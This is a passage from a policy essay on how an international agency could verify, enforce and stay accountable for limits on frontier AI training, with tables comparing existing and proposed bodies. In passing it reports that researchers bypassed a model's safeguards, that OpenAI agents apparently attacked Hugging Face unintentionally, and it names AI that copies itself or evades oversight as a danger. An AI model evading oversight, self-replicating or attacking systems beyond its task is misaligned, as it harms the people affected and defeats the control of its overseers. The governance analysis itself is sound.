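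An agency could respond by lowering the limit every year, but it would then have to watch many more sites and people. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. They could also examine the training data, for example to check whether a developer had used more AI-written text than the rules allowed. These inspections would require companies to reveal the methods that give them an advantage.

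The threefold rate is an average of past progress, made while thousands of people were free to work on the problem. A research ban might slow progress, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't say by how much.

### What partial checks can still do

Critics doubt that any of this amounts to an IAEA for AI. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban was technically almost impossible because advanced projects may be secret, AI has many users and people can easily build it into other systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works, collects similar objections, including that AI is a general-purpose technology and changes quickly.

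Hatz answers that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, because it shows which nuclear methods would fail for AI. Weighing material is one of them. Kozyulin's argument is strong against a ban on every use of AI, but much weaker against a limit on training runs that need tens of thousands of chips.

Brundage supports an IAEA for AI but thinks the attacks on Iran show its limits. Iran was bombed even though few people doubted the agency's main findings. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and Brundage expects similar gaps with AI. He writes that an agency could probably follow the ten largest data centres, but that the largest hundred would be much harder, and that it might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature that slowed its work.

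Brundage also worries that AI systems could change too quickly for inspectors to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which gave diplomats time to act. A dangerous change to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, although he says nobody yet knows whether the most dangerous steps would be that quick. If they were, inspections every few months would be too infrequent to stop them.

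Even if each check is unreliable, an agency can catch a cheat as long as one of them succeeds. If six independent checks each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. These figures are illustrative, and the checks would not be fully independent if one government controlled the buildings, the electricity records and the staff. With only two independent checks, the chance would fall to 51%. Even those odds might make a government hesitate to spend billions on a secret project, provided that discovery had consequences for it.

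Checks can be useful even if they can be defeated. Ansari suggests judging chip monitoring as the IAEA judges its seals, by whether tampering leaves evidence. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate itself a breach, so that a government could not shut inspectors out without other members noticing.

Governments can also limit the rules to what they can check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

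## How much sovereignty would each proposed agency require?

Members would give up almost no sovereignty to an AI agency that only published evidence, but they would give up more to one that could halt training runs than they do to any worldwide body now. The table below answers the six questions for six existing bodies and seven proposed ones. For the proposed bodies, the answers follow the published plans or, where the plans leave a point open, state what the design would need to work. The energy body is the authority that the United States proposed in 1946, and the lunar authority copies the one for the deep seabed.

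| Body | Can it bind a state that disagrees? | Can it look inside? | Who judges a breach? | What follows? | What does it own or run? | How does a state leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Only under an agreement the state signed | Yes, mostly at agreed points | Its Board, by majority | Lost aid, report to Security Council | One fuel store | Three months' notice (NPT) |
| WHO | Yes, unless it objects in time | Only if invited | Each government judges itself | Nothing | Offices, emergency stores | No clause |
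| ICAO | Yes, unless it opts out | Audits the regulator | Its Council, then a court | Other states restrict its airlines | Offices only | One year's notice |
| FATF | No, but it can list any country | Short visits by reviewers | Members, by consensus | Banks pull out | Offices only | Leaving does not prevent listing |
| ITU | Yes, unless it enters a reservation | No | Twelve elected specialists | A lost filing, or a request to stop | The frequency register | One year's notice |
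| Euratom | Yes, on many matters | Yes, by court order if refused | The EU's Court of Justice | Companies can lose their material | Nuclear fuel, on paper | Two years' notice, or by agreement |
| AI: scientific panel | No | No | No one | Nothing | Nothing | States are not members |
| AI: standards body | No, but members can refuse it trade | Reviews laws and regulators | Member governments | Lost chips and AI sales | Offices only | Freely, but trade limits stay |
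| AI: inspectorate | Only under an agreement the state signed | Yes, data centres and companies | Its board | A report, then members decide | Cameras and monitors | Notice long enough to act on |
| AI: joint laboratory | On budget and access | Only its own site | Its council | Lost access | Computing centre, models | After paying its share |
| AI: treaty to halt development | Yes, on training and research | Yes, continuously | Its executive council | Others may disable its chips | Monitoring systems | Notice long enough to act on |
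| Energy ownership body | Yes, with no veto over penalties | Its own staff run the plants | The authority and the Security Council | Penalties fixed in advance | Mines and plants | By seizing plants on its soil |
| Lunar resource authority | Yes, once it has joined | Mostly from orbit | A tribunal | Fines or a lost licence | The licences | One year's notice |

The FATF constrains governments more than the WHO does, even though it has no treaty and cannot bind anyone. The WHO can bind a country that does not object to its rules, but a country that ignores them faces no penalty. Governments rush laws through parliament to stay off the FATF's lists. A state that joins the FATF keeps all its legal sovereignty but has less practical freedom over its banking laws, because foreign banks will act on a bad report.

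Euratom has stronger powers of entry than most proposals would give an AI inspectorate. Six governments accepted those powers in 1957, when they already had a court they all trusted. The United States and China have no such court. An offer of American chips might persuade China to accept similar powers, as American uranium helped persuade the six, but the United States tightened its limits on those chips in November 2026.

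A joint AI laboratory would own more than any other proposed AI agency, yet it would take little authority from its members, who would contribute money but keep control of their own companies and laws. If the laboratory had a monopoly, however, its members would have to ban the same work at home, and they would give up about as much authority as under a treaty to halt development.

The lunar authority would require states to give up less sovereignty than its fines and licences suggest, because no state has legal authority over the Moon's surface. Members would give up a share of future profits and the freedom to mine first. The American objection to such a body therefore has less to do with sovereignty than with who would profit from the mining.

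### Where the large steps lie

A government that accepted an AI body's published standards would still decide what happens on its territory, as governments do under existing international standards. A bad report from ICAO's auditors or the FATF's reviewers can cost a country money, but only its government gives orders to its companies.

A state gives up much more sovereignty when inspectors don't need its permission for each visit. A WHO team needs an invitation every time. IAEA inspectors have standing permission for agreed points and need the state's agreement to go elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further by letting any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

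Governments have been wary of this power even after agreeing to it. No member seems to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. When Congress wrote the convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection he judged might threaten national security, although the treaty does not allow such refusals.

An AI inspectorate without the power to visit undeclared sites would mostly see places that nobody was trying to hide. Satellites and chip registers might point to a suspicious building, but inspectors would still need to get in. North Korea refused the IAEA this kind of access in 1993. Much of what an inspectorate could add to a standards body therefore depends on the power that states would be least willing to grant.

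The other large step is from inspecting work to owning or halting it. An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can only report it, and the run continues until somebody acts. A licensing body has to approve a run before it can start. If members deadlock, a run can therefore continue under an inspectorate but cannot start under a licensing body. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs in its middle band, so each government would have a veto over part of the other's AI industry.

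A temporary halt would require a state to give up less sovereignty. An AI agency's halt could expire automatically, as the WHO's temporary recommendations do. It might last 30 days unless members voted to extend it. The developer would know when it could resume work, barring an extension. If the danger lasted longer and members could not agree to extend the halt, the work could restart anyway.

### Who enforces if the Security Council is blocked

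The United States and China can veto UN sanctions, including sanctions on themselves. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists enforcement power among the questions still unsettled ahead of an informal UN General Assembly meeting on AI on 15 December 2026.

Countries that make chips and chip-making machines could act without the Council. If an agency's board found that a country had trained a forbidden model, members could deny it both, block its AI services and stop their engineers from servicing machines already there.

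These penalties would work slowly. Chips already delivered keep running, so a country with 29,000 of them could finish a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP before a shortage affected it. Losing foreign customers would hurt a commercial developer sooner, but a laboratory that works only for its country's army has none. Suppliers could more easily delay the next generation of models than stop the current one.

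The United States is already organising the suppliers through Pax Silica, a grouping it launched in December 2025. Seven countries signed its first, non-binding declaration, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. By the summer of 2026 it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow, Anews reported.

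The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full, lists what its signatories mean to protect, including goods, software and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a military advantage or economic leverage, and the ports, networks and power supplies behind the AI industry. It proposes five working groups but no inspectors, court or penalties. The signatories reaffirm cooperation "on the enforcement of our respective policies", so each country enforces its own rules with the others' help, and the country with the most export controls will probably get the most help.

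The Dutch experience suggests the same. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while lobbying against an American bill that would let Washington block some of ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). By December Congress was adding that bill, the MATCH Act, to its annual defence legislation. The bill would restrict both sales and servicing, and the Dutch and French governments strongly opposed it (IO+, 2026, *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition*). If it passes, American law will limit what the Netherlands' most valuable listed company may sell.

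Pax Silica's power therefore belongs to its members, above all the United States. Its founder, the American under secretary of state Jacob Helberg, told the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that he wanted American-led systems to be "the global default". The November text does not require suppliers to act when a model is dangerous.

An agency can benefit from power borrowed from its members, as ICAO and the FATF do. An AI agency could claim power of its own only if its findings could trigger penalties that its strongest member opposed. An AI treaty could allow this by copying the snapback mechanism in the 2015 Iran deal, so that export bans would take effect automatically unless most members voted against them, with the accused state and its main rival abstaining.

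Even an automatic rule would be hard to use against the United States. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and ASML's most advanced machines need light sources from its subsidiary in California. Other suppliers could therefore put far more pressure on China than on the United States.

### What small states would gain

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and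 Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that they stayed off worldwide for 18 days.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. This is a company's account of its own product, and the government has published less. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the process that ended the restrictions as informal negotiation.

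Foreign governments had no formal part in this. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that a European Commission spokesman said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", but the Commission could do little more than assess the damage. In India, the founder of the software company Zoho urged the government to get organisations to use smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026).

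Even a weak agency could have given these countries some recourse. Governments must justify long border delays to the WHO. Under a similar rule, Washington would have had to send its evidence to an outside body, and other members could have asked for a review.

Such a rule would not have forced the United States to restore access. World trade rules let a government restrict trade to protect its essential security, and the United States maintains that no panel may question that judgment. It would almost certainly insist on the same exception in an AI treaty. Small states would gain notice, reasons, a review and a vote on the standards.

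That is a modest gain, but countries would give up even less sovereignty for it. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes binding rules only for models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond earlier systems. Each government would keep full control of everything else, including content, data and industrial policy. The idea comes from banking, where governments agreed after 2008 on extra rules for banks whose failure would endanger the world economy and otherwise kept their own rules. Most countries have no developer near the proposed threshold, so they would give up only the right to set their own rules for models that their developers cannot build.

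The alternatives would burden them more. After the June order, Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician in Munich, called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He would instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. The EU might manage either approach, but Barbados could not. A third option is to ally with the supplier. Israel's government describes its place in Pax Silica as "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. That arrangement is valuable to Israel for as long as Washington wants it in the group.

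Competition between suppliers may protect small states better than any of these measures. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the US restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. A treaty that limited the number of developers would weaken that protection, so small states would need guaranteed access even more.

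### The risk of two tiers

On 26 June the American government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, the more powerful model, for some American organisations, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still discussing with the government when foreign partners could use Mythos 5 again.

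An international agency could make a temporary ranking like this last, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to doing this. Most members would agree not to build what a few companies already have and could keep, and they would see less of the evidence than the United States and China would.

Stauffacher would prevent this by putting access into the same bargain as the restrictions. Rich countries would fund regional computing centres, pay for open models as public goods and help other countries adapt them. He counts 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belong to none of the main international AI initiatives, and he doubts that they would join one that offered them only duties. He also warns that many developing countries think the nuclear powers did not fully keep their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology.

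Such promises are weak because inspectors cannot show that a rich country has shared too little, the way they can show that a country has trained a forbidden model. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by stating that poorer members' capacity to meet their obligations would depend on the money and technology they received. An AI treaty could promise poorer members a fixed amount of computing time and suspend their duties whenever they did not receive it.

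Under Trager's plan for a standards body, the penalties fall on countries that sell AI or want to build it, so a country that only buys AI would lose little by failing certification, and membership might give it a vote. A treaty to halt AI development would protect small states from dangerous models, if it worked, but they would depend as much as before on the two governments that ran it. They would also have no vote in a standards body whose members were all rich exporters.

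### Objections from the leading powers

The United States and China are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into their military computing centres. The best response is to exempt those centres from inspection and count the chips that go into them. A government could then move a forbidden training run to an exempt centre, much as France could build its bomb under Euratom's exemption for defence material. A cap on exempt chips would limit the damage. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 1,000 days on 2,900 chips, but armed forces will probably want far more chips than that. An agreement that exempted military centres would therefore have to accept some secret military runs.

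Commercial secrecy is an easier objection to answer, because companies already give outsiders access. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the American government and the UK's AI Security Institute test its safeguards, and it has since promised American officials expanded early access to new models. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Each country's own regulator could inspect its companies, and the international body could grade the regulator, as ICAO does. Chinese officials, for example, would then not need access to American companies' offices.

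If each country's regulator certified its own AI companies, Beijing would have to rely on an American regulator's findings, much as other countries relied on the Federal Aviation Administration's findings on the Boeing 737 MAX. For the largest training runs, both governments would want their own evidence, and engineers have not yet built the sealed devices that could provide it without exposing a company's code.

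The hardest objection is that a rival will cheat. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *World Roundup Trump’s Axis of Ignorance*, Matthew Kroenig argued in Foreign Policy that Washington should push ahead until it can trust Beijing. Trager also sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the two governments on the pace of development.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that the distrust will last. She argues that each government needs only enough confidence that the other is restrained too, which an agreement can supply by making cheating detectable and costly. Put as a formula, cheating does not pay if:

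gain from cheating < chance of being caught × cost of being caught

If checks caught a secret project 88% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed the gain by about 14% to deter a government from trying. If they caught it only 51% of the time, the penalty would have to be nearly twice the gain. No trade penalty would be large enough to deter a government that expects a secret project to bring it lasting military dominance.

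Wagman would therefore limit the agreement to preventing outcomes neither side wants, such as AI that copies itself or evades oversight. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, and would slow specified work when those signs appeared. A government would gain less by cheating on a rule like this, because a system that escaped control would endanger the country that built it.

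Kroenig's position is stronger if leaders believe they can do dangerous work safely and win the race by doing so. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives them reason to doubt they can do it safely, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. Washington would also learn nothing more about Chinese projects by pushing ahead, whereas even a partial system of inspection would give it some information.

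## How could governments keep such an agency accountable?

Inspectors who could enter data centres and read a company's code would have a lot of power, and someone would need to be able to penalise them for misusing it. Governments already control international agencies by choosing their board members, funding them, appointing and dismissing their heads, auditing them, rewriting their treaties and leaving. These tools can all improve an agency's work, but a powerful government can also use them to suppress a finding it dislikes.

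Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe accountability as a right to hold someone to a standard, judge whether they have met it and penalise them if they have not. It works after the event, unlike a veto, which stops a decision before anyone takes it. They identify seven mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Who judges | What the agency or its staff may lose |
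|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Senior officials inside the organisation | Promotion, pay or a job |
| Supervisory | Member governments | Freedom to act, or the head's post |
| Fiscal | Whoever provides the money | Part of the budget |
| Legal | Courts and tribunals | Damages, authority or, in criminal cases, liberty |
| Market | Investors and customers | Sales or cheap capital |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Their cooperation |
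| Public reputation | The public and other organisations | Prestige and trust |

Market accountability would hardly affect an agency that sells nothing, though it does affect the companies it inspects.

Grant and Keohane also distinguish "delegation", in which officials answer to those who gave them their power, from "participation", in which they answer to the people their decisions affect. Arguments about the World Bank often go unresolved because its staff believe they answer to governments, while campaigners want them to answer to the villagers a dam would displace.

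Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states, because governments supervise them closely and control their money. However, these organisations answer mainly to the most powerful governments. Grant and Keohane's conclusion is convincing for the World Bank, whose directors can read its loan files. An AI inspectorate would be harder to supervise, because most member governments would be voting on evidence they were not allowed to see.

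### Seats on the board

The IAEA has about 180 members but only 35 seats on its Board. Under its Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any region those ten leave out. That currently makes 13. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects the other 22 for two years, and most cannot stand again immediately. In September 2025 it elected eleven, including Belgium, Niger, Saudi Arabia and Togo (IAEA, 2025). The industrial countries can therefore stay on the Board for decades while most others take turns.

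*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces governments' arguments over these seats since 1955. India warned in the first negotiations that domination by a few industrial countries could produce "a colonial situation". African and Middle Eastern states expected two elected seats on the first Board under an informal understanding, but the Conference gave them only one. After the Conference again elected no African country in 1961, the Board invited two to attend without a vote. Ghana and Tunisia accepted, though some governors had called the offer "second-class membership". By 1977 African countries made up 23% of the members (25 of 109) but held 15% of the seats.

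In 1999 members approved enlarging the IAEA Board to 43 seats, but the change has still not taken effect. Two-thirds of all members must accept it. The Board and the Conference must also each approve, by 90% of the votes cast, a list that assigns every member to a region. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some told him the subject was too sensitive and others said there were several lists. Mayhew notes that twelve members belong to no region, so they cannot sit on the Board.

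Governments have not managed to replace the "most advanced" test either. A working group in 1988 tried six formulas and found none satisfactory. An expert group in the 1990s largely agreed on criteria but not on how to weight them.

Members of an AI agency would have the same quarrel over seats, about a technology that changes faster. The founders could avoid some of it by reserving seats for the members with the most computing power and recalculating the list every three years, without amending the treaty. But the agency would most need to inspect those same members, so they should not hold a majority.

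### Money

The IAEA's Board sets the budget by a two-thirds majority, and the Conference must approve it. Members pay according to a scale modelled on the UN's. Under the Statute, a member that owes two years' dues or more loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the delay was beyond the member's control.

At the WHO, money can give a donor more influence than a vote does. Most of the agency's income has come from voluntary contributions, and donors have earmarked most of those. Polio eradication was for years its largest programme, partly because the Gates Foundation and several governments gave money specifically for it. Eradicating polio is a good cause, but the WHO's Assembly, where each country has one vote, might have spent the money differently.

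In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in steps until they cover half of the base budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved the first 20% rise in 2023 and another in 2025. Dues are harder for a single donor to control than voluntary contributions, but they would not fully protect the organisation from losing a large member, as the American withdrawal has shown.

An AI inspectorate could refuse earmarked money for inspections and cap each member's share of the budget. If it cost €150 million a year and one member paid 22%, that member's departure would leave a gap of €33 million. A 10% cap would reduce the gap to €15 million, which the others could cover more easily. But with a low cap, poorer members would have to pay more, or the agency would have to do less.

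### Choosing and removing the head

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the global ban on those weapons. Members renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000. In March 2002 the United States, a major funder, asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call for his resignation. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all the Council's members, and received 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions.

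The United States then requested a special session of the full Conference, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the delegations present supported the dismissal, but it passed easily because the Conference counts only votes for and against. If the Council had counted votes the same way, it would have asked him to resign a month earlier.

American officials accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and damaging staff morale. He alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also said Washington wanted him out because he was persuading Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought his inspectors there while the United States was preparing its case for war.

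He took the dismissal to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over a political decision by the Conference, the OPCW's highest body. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges answered that ending an official's contract early is an administrative act, even when the reasons are political. They found the Conference's reasons "extremely vague" and set the dismissal aside. They held that members could exceptionally remove a head for grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the defence.

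The judges awarded Bustani his pay until May 2005, when his term would have ended, and €50,000 in damages. They did not rule on the alleged threat over funding. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor had been in office for a year. The ruling was right in principle, but it cost the United States very little, since the OPCW paid the damages from funds that all members contribute.

Officials who win their case at a tribunal may still wait years for protection. Kanth (2026) reported in *Trade* in February that the same tribunal had ordered the World Trade Organization (WTO) to compensate two deputy heads. The WTO's director-general had ended their contracts soon after she took office in March 2021.

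The United States had less success against Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA and had disputed American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme. In 2005 it opposed a third term for him, found too little support and joined the consensus for his reappointment. Other governments can therefore protect an agency's head if they are willing to offend its largest funder, though 43 of them abstained in the 2002 vote.

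An AI agency's treaty could list the grounds for dismissing the agency's head, require a hearing before independent judges and count abstentions as votes against dismissal. It could also limit the head to one long term, since a head who hopes to be reappointed has a reason to avoid offending the members who decide.

### Audit and courts

Between 1996 and 2003 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, under UN supervision. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, concluded in 2005 that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illicit payments from companies in the scheme. The UN's internal auditors had reported weaknesses while the programme was running, but member governments had not seen their reports. In December 2004 the General Assembly gave any member government the right to read such reports on request.

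Most agencies also hire a national audit office to check their accounts. Accountants could tell an AI agency's members whether it had overpaid for cameras, but not whether its inspectors had missed a secret training run. To check the inspectors' work, members would need a small team of security-cleared technical reviewers who repeated a sample of the inspections and reported to the board instead of the agency's head.

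Courts can do less than auditors to hold such an agency accountable, because international organisations have legal immunity. The IAEA's Statute gives the agency and its staff the immunities they need for their work, and separate agreements with members define those immunities. Without them, a government that disliked an inspector could have a local court order the inspector's arrest.

Immunity can also leave victims without compensation. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. Haitians sued the UN in New York, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity. The UN's Secretary-General apologised later that year and announced a fund to help, but governments gave only a small part of the money requested.

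Some organisations have less protection from lawsuits. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Indian fishermen and farmers who had sued the World Bank's private lending arm over a coal plant it had financed. The judges held that the lender had only the same immunity as a foreign government, which people can sue over some commercial activities.

Companies would worry most about inspectors copying or leaking their models' weights. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the head of the OPCW can waive an official's immunity after a serious breach of confidentiality, but the organisation itself is not liable for what its staff disclose. AI companies would probably not accept this lack of liability. An arbitration panel backed by an insurance fund would let them claim compensation without giving national courts authority over the agency.

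### Review dates and exit

Members can also hold an agency to account by deciding at fixed times whether it should continue in the same form. The IAEA's Statute put a general review on the agenda once, at the fifth annual conference after it took effect. Since then, a member has had to propose a review and win a majority vote for it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its members more leverage by requiring them to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a limited period. States without nuclear weapons could have insisted on a short extension and demanded more disarmament before the next one. In 1995 they agreed to make the treaty permanent, in return for promises that included stronger five-yearly reviews. The 2015 and 2022 reviews both ended without an agreed text.

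A fixed end date can also terminate a useful agreement. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which limited long-range nuclear weapons and provided for inspections, expired in February 2026 with no successor. An AI agreement could avoid both problems if its basic duties were permanent but the agency's most intrusive powers lapsed every five years unless a majority renewed them.

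A government can penalise an agency by leaving it. Any IAEA member can now do so by written notice, though it still owes that year's dues. The United States quit the International Labour Organization in 1977, complaining that politics had taken over its work, and the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. When the country rejoined in 1980, President Jimmy Carter said the other members had reduced the politics and strengthened due process. Here, as at the Universal Postal Union, a small member would have achieved much less by leaving.

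### Inspectors who worked for someone else

Iraq had a different reason to distrust UN inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. The commission had few employees of its own. Governments lent it experts and kept paying them, and the United States supplied much of its intelligence.

Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US agencies had used the inspectors' work in Iraq as cover to intercept military communications, partly without the commission's knowledge. American officials said the agencies had been helping to find hidden weapons. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, mostly to excuse its own obstruction, and the reports showed that the accusation was partly true. The commission's chairman had already withdrawn the inspectors in December 1998, just before American and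 British air strikes, and Iraq never let the commission back.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM, its weapons inspectorate in Iraq, with one whose staff worked under UN contracts. The new inspectorate's head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. An AI agency would need the same rule, because it too would rely on members' satellites and spies to find undeclared sites.

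The IAEA has rules to protect what its inspectors learn. Under its Statute, staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information, and member states promise not to try to influence staff. Under its model safeguards agreement, the agency may pass details to the Board only as far as the Board needs them, and it can examine sensitive design documents on the state's premises instead of taking copies.

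These protections also make it harder to hold the agency to account. If inspectors withhold their raw evidence, other governments have to trust their conclusions. The technical reviewers described above would help if they came from several countries and none of them worked for an intelligence service.

### A breach by a powerful member

Suppose an AI agency's inspectors conclude that one of the leading AI countries has trained a model with ten times the permitted computing power at an undeclared site. What happens next depends on how the members take decisions:

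| | Board like the IAEA's | Body that decides by consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the report? | The agency's head, then all 35 governors | Delegates, usually in confidence |
| Who votes? | Every governor, including the accused | Nobody |
| Who can block a finding? | Only a majority, or half the votes in a tie | Any member, including the accused |
| Who can appeal? | The accused, to arbitrators or a court | Usually nobody, as there is no decision |

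The IAEA's Director General must pass a report of a breach to the Board of Governors. At least 24 governors must be present for a vote and abstentions do not count, so if 24 vote and the rest abstain, 13 votes are enough to find a breach. The 2025 finding against Iran passed with many abstentions. A leading AI country would almost certainly have a designated seat on a similar AI agency's board, so it would read the report early, argue against it and vote. The treaty could bar a country from voting on its own case, as the Chicago Convention does with parties to a dispute in ICAO's Council.

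After a finding of non-compliance, the IAEA's Board must tell all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, so even a state that can veto sanctions cannot keep the finding from other governments. Disputes about the Statute go to the International Court of Justice unless the parties agree on another method. An AI treaty should state whether a finding stands during an appeal. If an appeal suspended the finding, a state could finish using a forbidden model before the court ruled.

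In a body that decides by consensus, an accused member can block a decision by objecting or staying away. Under New START, American and Russian officials settled compliance questions by consensus in a joint commission. Wasil and colleagues report that by January 2023 Russia had not met for a session since October 2021, and the United States could do no more than accuse it publicly. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on arms exports, Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the lists of controlled goods.

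A partial solution is "consensus minus one", under which the country concerned cannot block a decision, but a single loyal ally still can. Members of the OECD's convention against bribery approve reports on one another this way, according to the IPS Journal. European governments used a similar rule to suspend Yugoslavia from their security conference in 1992.

Under majority voting, no single country can veto a penalty. In April 2021, after Russia had protected Syria in the Security Council for years, the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights for using chemical weapons. But the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them. They might accept a board that could publish its inspectors' factual findings by simple majority but needed a larger majority to impose penalties. Other governments could then decide for themselves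 whether to stop selling chips to the offender.

### Answering to people

Only governments can use the tools described so far. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations are not democratic and probably cannot be. Citizens already have little influence over their own country's foreign policy, he wrote, and would have even less over a body that covers many more people. He called these organisations "bureaucratic bargaining systems". They may be worth having, but he thought governments should treat the loss of democracy as a drawback and not call the organisations democratic.

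Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) proposed that a legitimate international institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice such as violating basic human rights, do better than any feasible alternative, and keep to its own stated purposes and procedures. It must also be open enough for outsiders to challenge how it works and whom it answers to. The IAEA could meet most of these conditions. An AI agency whose reports went only to the US and Chinese governments would probably not be open enough.

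The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, wants more direct participation. She proposes three stages:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft constitution for AI within months.
2. People from many countries would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating.
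3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She points to an online forum that Meta ran in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries as evidence that deliberation on this scale is possible. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, starting with climate.

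Landemore concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers have their own biases. She cites The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. The companies would also control the models. Her later stages are meant to correct for this but would take years.

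A citizens' assembly could reasonably advise on what an AI agency should forbid, but it could not supervise inspections, because its members would serve briefly and could not see secret evidence. It would have more influence if the agency's board had to reply in public to each recommendation within, say, six months, though embarrassment would still be the only penalty it could impose.

### Companies that know more than their inspectors

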